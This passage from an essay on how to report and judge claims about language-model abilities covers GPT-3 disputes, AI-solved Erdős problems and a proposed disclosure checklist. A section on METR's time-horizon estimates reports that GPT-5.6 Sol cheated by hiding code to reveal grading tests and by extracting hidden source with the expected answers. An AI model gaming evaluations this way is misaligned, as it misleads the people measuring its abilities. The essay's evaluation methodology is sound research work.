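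Defenders could still change the procedure after seeing a failure, as Gwern did. Another LessWrong user had tried rictic's instruction on new questions, and GPT-3 had labeled a question about who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were as nonsense. Gwern repeated the question and got several different answers, none of which seems to have been right. He then ran the remaining questions with a setting that draws 20 samples and returns the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. GPT-3's response to most of the unanswerable questions was now that there was no record of the answer, a clear improvement. But its response was "yo be real" when he asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, which it had answered correctly for the other user.

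Gwern concluded that the ability was there and that bad sampling had hidden it. He may have been right, and the ranking was automatic, so he didn't supply the answers himself. But he had changed the sampling method after seeing where the original one failed, and GPT-3's earlier answers in the session, which affect its later ones, were also different. To test his conclusion, he would have had to settle on the instruction and the ranking first, then try both on questions nobody had used before.

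Davis got a similar false alarm after instructing GPT-3 to answer logically and to explain when a question was nonsensical. In October 2022 he wrote that he was having trouble growing delphiniums and asked for suggestions. GPT-3 answered that the question was illogical because it presupposed that the person being asked was an expert. The instruction therefore seems to have made GPT-3 more likely to reject sensible questions too, although this is one example from a collection that Davis had weighted toward failures.

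The dispute faded when newer models no longer needed the instruction. Users reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, handled Hofstadter's examples without it. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) excerpts an interview in which he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and added "that just shows that I'm naive". None of this settles whether GPT-3 could reliably tell nonsense from unusual questions in 2020, because ChatGPT was a different model with further training.

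### Rerunning the 2020 prompts

Critics and admirers also returned to the prompts from Marcus and Davis's 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. In *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 six prompts that the original had failed. He counted four answers as right and gave half credit for a fifth, in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court and considers how to excuse it. In the cranberry juice story, the drinker no longer died but took a sip to see whether the grape juice had ruined the taste.

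Alexander had also rerun nine prompts from an earlier article by Marcus about GPT-2, and the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked the answers. Since OpenAI could have trained the model on Marcus's published examples, he tried a similar question alongside each of the nine. He found no sign that OpenAI had added the answers by hand.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that testing only past failures let Alexander detect improvement but not deterioration. They reran all 80 of their prompts on a version called text-davinci-002. It answered that there were five frogs on the log instead of seven, although the original version had got this right.

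Selecting failures also makes an unchanged model seem to improve. If a model answers each question in a set correctly half the time, and someone reruns only the questions it failed, it will get about half of them right. Two of Alexander's four clear successes, the dining table and the lemonade stirred with a cigarette, are weak evidence of improvement because the original GPT-3 had failed each at one temperature and succeeded at the other.

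Davis and Marcus scored 40 of the 80 new answers as successes, or 50%, compared with 45% of the 157 tests in 2020, and concluded that there had been only a slight improvement. But the 2020 figure combines two temperatures, while all the new answers come from one. Separating the old results gives a different picture:

| Year | Temperature | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 59% | 6% | 35% |
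| 2020 | 0.7 | 31% | 15% | 55% |
| 2022 | 0.7 | 50% | 10% | 40% |

At temperature 0.7, the success rate rose by 19 points, which is more than luck would usually produce with about 80 prompts. The new version still did worse at 0.7 than the old one had at 0. Davis and Marcus didn't run the new version at 0, so we can't tell how much of the remaining difference was due to the temperature. The choice of prompts also affects the comparison, because Davis and Marcus had originally excluded the ones that AI Dungeon handled well, so the test couldn't show any improvement on those.

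The rerun supplied a check that was missing in 2020, when the drinker came to harm in GPT-3's output whatever the added ingredient was. With grape juice, the new version's output was that the drink wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine. With bleach, the drinker spat it out, and the text went on to describe burns, vomiting and possible death. The output therefore depended on the ingredient, but it still wasn't reliable, since in another continuation suntan lotion seemed to have no effect on the juice.

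In his reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus agreed that the probability of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3 (Alexander quotes the passage in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*). But he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. A higher success rate on old examples doesn't by itself show whether that problem remains.

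### When the model changes between tests

Gary Smith, an economist sceptical of AI, suspected that OpenAI was manually correcting the GPT-3 mistakes he published. In January 2022 he had asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and got contradictory answers, one of which included a question about whether he had a TV. In March he asked twice more and both times got the sensible answer that it wasn't safe. He had also read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to label data, and he guessed that they were making the corrections.

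Smith tested the idea by asking new questions on 18 March and repeating them the next day. Several answers went from vague to definite overnight. When he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 first gave a vague answer, then recommended the match the next day. When he asked about a box or a match instead, the answer was vague again. He took this to confirm that someone had corrected only the answer to the exact question he had asked.

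The evidence was weaker than it looked, because GPT-3's answers to the same question vary at random. Someone else asked it the campfire question several times in one sitting and was told both "A match" and that either a match or a bat would do. If GPT-3 gives vague answers half the time, a person who re-asks only the questions that got vague answers will see about half of them improve overnight and none get worse. Smith's and Alexander's tests both had this flaw.

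The contractors had in fact written and ranked example answers, which OpenAI used to train a later version of the model, called InstructGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company did not hire copywriters to edit generated answers, and Smith then said he had been mistaken. Random sampling can explain the changes from one day to the next. It less convincingly explains the improvement between January and March, when several questions that had produced nonsense began to get the same sensible answer every time. OpenAI may have switched to a newer version without Smith noticing, but he had no record of which version had given which answer.

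Smith could have distinguished these explanations by asking each question twenty times on each date. If a question had received two sensible answers in January and nineteen in March, chance would have been very unlikely to explain the difference, and he would have had good evidence that the system had changed. He still wouldn't have known why, because training on similar questions, training on his exact question and a hidden edit can all produce the same jump. To separate these causes, he would have needed to ask reworded versions of the question many times each.

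Once a company has replaced a model, outsiders may be unable to check old results. Suppose someone publishes a success in 2020 and the same prompt fails for a critic in 2022. The first result may have been luck, or the newer version may have lost the ability, as may have happened with the frogs. If the critic publishes a failure in 2020 and the prompt works in 2022, the old model may have been able to do the task all along, or the new one may have learned to do it in training. To decide between these explanations, researchers need more samples from the old model. If the company has withdrawn it, the only evidence left is what people recorded at the time, which for many of the disputed GPT-3 results is a single answer.

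A search for prompts has the same limitation. If a thorough search fails on one version of a model, it is less likely that a working prompt exists for that version. The next version may respond to different prompts, so the result applies to it only to the extent that the two are similar. People used the name "GPT-3" for the original 2020 model, for text-davinci-002 and sometimes for the model behind AI Dungeon, so it was easy to answer a claim about one of them with evidence from another.

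New models can, however, refute predictions about new models. In February 2025, Benjamin Todd argued in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were much better at the kinds of task that Marcus still cited as failures. That is good evidence against a claim that language models will never do such tasks, but hardly any evidence about what GPT-3 could do. Alexander had already made his own optimism testable by betting a reader called Vitor that, within three years, newer image generators would overcome the mistakes he had seen in OpenAI's DALL-E.

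## What recent claims disclosed and what a report should contain

Companies now publish much more about their results than GPT-3's early users did, especially in mathematics, where a model can attempt problems that nobody has solved and a computer can sometimes check the proof. But companies still differ widely in how much they disclose about the number of attempts and failures behind those results.

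### Two solutions or five

Many of the recent claims are about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 were still unsolved when Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) appeared on 1 September. Some of the problems are central to whole fields of mathematics, while others had attracted little attention and turned out to be easy once someone tried. Readers therefore can't tell much about how hard a problem was from the news that a model has solved "an Erdős problem".

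Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, asked Bloom for the unsolved problems he thought most significant and difficult, and he chose 68. Epoch then gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

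Astra had only two successes, so its success rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. But readers can work out that range because Epoch AI gives the number of problems, the number of attempts and the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that earlier demonstrations "fall short of a systematic study".

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the software around the model. Counting these, Astra solved five of the problems at least once:

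| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| All others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in the original test. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so repeating the original test might never have produced them. The larger budget probably explains more of the rise from two solved problems to five than the extra attempts, although the software changes may also have helped. Epoch AI still gives Astra's score as 3%.

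The cheapest successes on the five problems cost $1,586 in total, while all the attempts cost over $220,000. An announcement that Astra had solved five important open problems for about $317 each would be true, but it would leave out more than 99% of the spending.

Even the number 68 depends on how the problems are counted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test has 68 conjectures but covers only 65 of Bloom's numbered problems. One of these problems asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. It appears three times, once for each possible answer, so a model that found the number would settle three items at once. That would have raised Astra's score from 3% to 7%.

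### What a checked proof settles

If Lean accepts a proof for problem 126, the proof is valid whether Astra needed one attempt or a thousand. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results of this kind an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. They are much stronger evidence for the argument GPT-3's defenders made than any GPT-3 transcript was, because nobody gets a long valid proof by luck.

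Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out. Lean also doesn't check whether the result was already known or whether a person suggested the main idea.

A success rate is different because it depends on the failures. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a "selection of ten results". According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), all ten came with Lean proofs. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each but gave no figure for the problems it had spent money on without success. A reader could accept every proof and still not know whether Astra had solved ten of twelve problems or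 ten of two thousand.

Publishing the successes also makes them easier to repeat. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a user who reported that two models already on sale, Sol and Fable, had since proved one of the results, the existence of a nonsofic group (a kind of algebraic object), in an ordinary chat window. This is good evidence that the older models could do the proof. But it doesn't show how Sol would do on a list of unsolved problems, because even a user who gives no hints has learned from OpenAI which problem to try.

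Google DeepMind disclosed how many problems it tried with Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Early in 2026, Aletheia worked through all 700 Erdős problems then open, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that it solved four of them (0.6%) on its own. A later DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine of 353 (2.5%), according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Neither figure is comparable with Astra's 3%, because Bloom chose his 68 problems for their difficulty, while Aletheia attempted every open problem.

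A total such as four out of 700 also doesn't show how many wrong proofs came with the right ones. In an invented example, one system offers 200 proofs and another offers five, and each gets four right. Both have solved four problems out of 700, but mathematicians have to read 50 proofs for each correct one from the first system and fewer than two from the second. To tell the systems apart, a reader needs to know how many proofs each one offered, how many were valid, how many of those answered the intended question, and how many of those were new.

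### How OpenAI chose its First Proof answers

First Proof is a test of questions that arose in mathematicians' own research. Anyone could enter the first round, in February 2026. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published an attempt at each, so it didn't hide any failures. OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the attempts were probably correct. It had first believed its answer to problem 2 was also correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

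Readers know less about how OpenAI got each answer. For some problems it published "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. After hearing from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT to check them and improve their style. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

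The choice among "a few attempts" matters least, since even choosing from eight would add only three bits of luck. The suggestions about strategy matter more, because a person who sees that one attempt nearly worked and sends the model back to the same idea is doing part of the search, much like someone who chooses each paragraph of a GPT-3 story before the next one is generated. OpenAI later added an appendix with examples that "aim to simulate" these exchanges. The examples help, but only the real transcripts would show who first thought of each step.

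Scientific American reported that First Proof's rules had barred people from giving mathematical help. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped set up the test, asked how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved.

OpenAI was also still training the model during the test. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said the model could solve problems 9 and 10 at first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that. The five good answers therefore came from several versions of the model. The last version may well have been able to produce all five, but confirming this would require a separate run.

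The organisers removed most of these uncertainties in the second round by running the models themselves. They allowed no human help and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers, according to Nature.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September 2026, announced that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It didn't say which ones, and some mathematicians complained that they had no proofs to check. OpenAI released the proofs on 6 October, in 722 manuscripts. This time it included the number of problems it had tried, which was roughly 4,000 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

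Neither the number of manuscripts nor the number of distinct results gives the model's success rate. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 gives 18%, but OpenAI grouped them into 372 families, and one family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs of the same thing. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, which is closer. However, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times Australia, says OpenAI published the manuscripts it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems too. Some families report progress on a problem rather than a full solution, and some of the proofs may be wrong.

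About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof when Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* described the release. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results, or 4% of the problems tried. On 7 October OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

The number of problems a model tried affects how much a reader should trust each proof that no computer has checked. Suppose a model writes 300 correct proofs and 3,700 wrong ones, and a reviewer accepts every correct proof and 3% of the wrong ones (again, the figures are invented). The reviewer accepts 411 proofs, and 111 of them, or 27%, are wrong. If the model had written the same 300 correct proofs but only 300 wrong ones, the reviewer would have accepted nine wrong proofs, or 3% of those accepted. The real review was probably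 better than this. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi argued that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and that they had found few in the first days.

OpenAI said that most of the results came from one fixed procedure, but that the exceptions included two of the most prominent results. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, and the other a case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. People had also edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read. Anyone calculating how often the fixed procedure works should leave out both results, however important they are mathematically.

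Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people did little to guide the model towards the answers. But a tester can run the same prompt many times and publish only a run that worked, so a report should give the number of attempts at each problem as well as the number of problems attempted. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat claims of success from one prompt as unverified until others could run the model.

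Engadget reported that OpenAI had not released its prompts, but thezvi quotes a prompt line telling the model to resolve the problem even if it is "open". That line contains no mathematics, so it looks like elicitation. It may stop the model from giving up, but it can't supply a proof. To rule out more substantial help, a reader would need the whole prompt for each problem.

| Claim | Problems tried | Reported successes | Difficulty in reading it as a success rate |
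|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, early 2026 | 700 | 4 | Easy and hard problems mixed |
| OpenAI on First Proof, February | 10 | About 5 | Human help, and several versions of the model |
| OpenAI's ten results, August | Not given | 10 | No count of failures |
| Astra in Epoch AI's test, September | 68 | 2 | Small number of successes |
| Astra in Epoch AI's further attempts | 68 | 5 | Budgets and software varied |
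| OpenAI's manuscripts, October | About 4,000 | 372 families | Selected for significance, and only partly checked |

### METR's three time horizons

Testers can also change a result after the model has finished, by choosing how to score it. In June 2026, METR, which tests AI models, published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks (METR, 2026). A time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

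Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same set of runs:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
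|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR didn't consider any of them a robust measurement of what Sol could do.

Suppose a model attempts a task twenty times. It succeeds honestly in six attempts, fails honestly in six and cheats in eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if the tester excludes the attempts where it cheated. Someone who wanted an impressive or an unimpressive result could choose the rule after seeing all three rates.

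Counting the cheating as success is the hardest choice to defend, because a model that has found the expected answer hasn't shown that it can write the program. Counting it as failure, which is METR's standard practice, may be too harsh, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Leaving the cheating attempts out follows Harding and Sharadin, who discard outputs where a model wasn't trying. But this may leave too narrow a set of tasks, as it did here, where METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

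METR added that the wording of its instructions may affect how often a model cheats. So the prompt can change the result by affecting both how well the model performs and how many of its runs the scoring rule excludes.

A model that found a correct proof but couldn't translate it into Lean within $300 would score nothing on Epoch AI's test. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI. Astra's 3% is therefore its success rate at both solving the problems and formalising the solutions, and its success rate at solving them alone may be higher.

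### What to disclose

Mathematicians have already listed some of the information they want. In 2026, hundreds of people signed the Leiden Declaration, which objected to results being announced in press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them. OpenAI's announcement that September led to more specific requests. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asked mathematicians how companies should release such results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) then recommended that companies publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, and the time taken and estimated cost for each result. A company releasing many results should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model had failed to solve.

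This would have answered Willison's question about OpenAI's ten results. But the company decides which problems are comparable, and it can report every failed problem without saying how many attempts it made at the ones it solved. Listing all the problems, with the number of attempts at each, resolves both issues.

For claims about language models in general, a report needs nine items:

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
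|---|---|
| Attempt count, for problems, prompts and samples | Taking a rare success for a typical one |
| Full prompt and settings | Crediting the model with information in the prompt |
| How the tester found the prompt | Expecting ordinary users to get the same result |
| Who selected the outputs, and by what rule | Crediting the model with a person's ability to recognise the right answer |
| Results on held-out items | Taking a lucky prompt for a good one |
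| Guess rate, or a control | Taking a score that a system without the ability could get for evidence of the ability |
| Human edits | Crediting the model with a person's corrections |
| Model version and test dates | Using evidence about one model to judge another |
| All outputs, including failures | Having to trust the tester's marking |

These items depend on one another. The Guardian's count of its attempts was of limited use without the eight essays, and readers couldn't calculate a success rate from Marcus and Davis's full list of outputs without the prompts they had dropped.

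The selection rule should also cover scoring, and the tester should choose the rule before seeing the results. If two rules are reasonable, the report can give the score under both, as METR did.

Besides warning readers that a score is too high, the attempt count can help show how good a result to expect from a given amount of searching. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed that researchers report this for each amount of searching, instead of only the best result they found. The paper dealt with searches over training settings, but the idea works equally well for prompts.

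Suppose a tester tries $B$ prompts and puts their scores in order, from $v_1$, the lowest, to $v_B$, the highest. Someone who tried only $n$ of those prompts, chosen at random, would on average get a best score of

$$\sum_{i=n}^{B} v_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the $i$th score is the highest of the $n$, by the same kind of counting that gives the standard estimate of pass@k. Suppose five prompts get scores of 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 from model A, and 40, 45, 50, 55 and 80 from model B (these scores are invented). The expected best scores are:

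| Prompts tried | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 54 |
| 2 | 63 | 63 |
| 3 | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 63.8 | 75 |
| 5 | 64 | 80 |

A report that gave only the best scores would put model B ahead by 16 points, but a user who tries only one prompt would do better with model A. Dodge and colleagues found published comparisons in which researchers would have reached a different conclusion with a larger or smaller search. The scores in such a table should come from held-out items, because otherwise the best score will partly reflect luck.

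### Cost, secrecy and contaminated questions

The most practical objection to all this is the expense, but most of the nine items are records of what the tester did anyway. Software can save every prompt and output automatically, as skybrian wanted for GPT-3 in 2020. Making further attempts is more expensive. Epoch AI's cost about ten times as much as its main test, and few people who post a striking transcript will spend even a hundredth of that.

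Held-out tests and repeated runs cost money, but a tester can limit them to a random sample of the problems. Running 100 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems five times each would take 500 runs, an eighth of what it takes to try the whole list once, and would show how much the results vary. Formal proofs can be much more expensive. AGMAI accepts that a company may publish without one if producing it would delay publication too long, as long as the company clearly states what a computer has and hasn't checked.

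Companies may also want to keep an unreleased model's reasoning, or the software around it, secret from competitors, but the number of attempts reveals very little. OpenAI printed that number beside its GPT-2 samples in 2019, while it was withholding the model.

An outside tester can examine some of what a company won't publish. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's full reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR said it had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential information, and that it hadn't changed any conclusions because of the review. It also acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. This kind of testing can't fully replace publication unless the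 tester is free to report a bad result.

A company that keeps something secret should claim less. If it publishes a proof but hides the prompt, it can still claim to have the proof, but it can't expect readers to accept that the model found it without help.

The last objection is that disclosure spoils the test. Once a tester publishes questions and answers, later models may learn them in training, and a high score may reflect only memorization. One solution is to write new questions. According to Nature, First Proof's second round used ten questions that researchers had answered in their own work but not yet published.

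Epoch AI publishes its problems and plans to correct for contamination afterwards. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned these solutions, because the latest training cutoff published for any of them was in June. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before those models' training data ended and compare all models on the rest.

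This is fair, but it makes the test harder. If Epoch AI left out all 17, the remaining 51 would be problems no one had solved, and Astra's score would fall from 3% to zero. A new model that solved one of the 51 would score only 2%, but would still have done better than Astra. A report that uses such a filter therefore also has to give the older models' scores on the filtered set.

Testers can also publish everything about the practice questions they used to find a prompt and keep the held-out questions private. Readers then have to trust the tester about the private questions, so it helps if someone outside the company holds them.

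### One claim reported twice

Imagine that a company has built a model for finding mistakes in computer programs. Its first announcement might read:

> Our new model finds bugs that experienced programmers miss. We gave it a program that had puzzled our engineers for a week, and it found the faulty line in under a minute.

The story may be entirely true, but a reader can't tell how many programs the engineers tried, what they told the model, or whether they had already narrowed the search to a few lines. Also, no result would disprove the claim, because the company can answer any failure by saying that the model finds other bugs.

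The company could have written this instead:

> When told that a 40-line program contains exactly one faulty line, our model identifies the line about half the time. We tested the version dated 1 March, at temperature 1, from 3 to 5 March. We wrote 12 prompts and tried each once on 50 practice programs. The best scored 58%, and the typical prompt scored 44%. We then ran the best prompt, unchanged, once on each of 200 new programs that we wrote after the model's training data ended. The model named the faulty line in 96 of them, or 48%. Guessing would find 2.5% of the faulty lines, and our previous model found 11% with the same prompt. We also gave the new model 50 programs with no faults, and it named a faulty line in every one. A script marked the answers, and nobody edited them. We decided beforehand to count an answer as wrong if it named two lines. Nine answers named the right line and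 one other, and counting those as right would raise the score to 52.5%. The example in our advertisement is one of seven successes among 30 programs that our staff tried before this test. We have published the prompts, the programs and all 1,080 outputs.

The best prompt's score fell from 58% to 48% on new programs, so some of its lead on the practice programs was probably luck. A score of 48% is still far above guessing and well above the previous model's score, so neither luck nor the prompt alone can explain it. The results on programs without faults show a serious limitation. With this prompt, the model can often locate a mistake in a program known to have one, but it can't determine whether a program has a mistake.

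The second version drops the comparison with experienced programmers, because the company didn't test the programmers on the same 200 programs. Other people can test its smaller claim. Allowing for chance, the results put the model's success rate on programs of this kind between about 41% and 55%. If an outsider ran the published prompt on another 200 such programs and the model found the faulty line in only 60 of them, the company would have to explain what was different about those programs or withdraw the claim.
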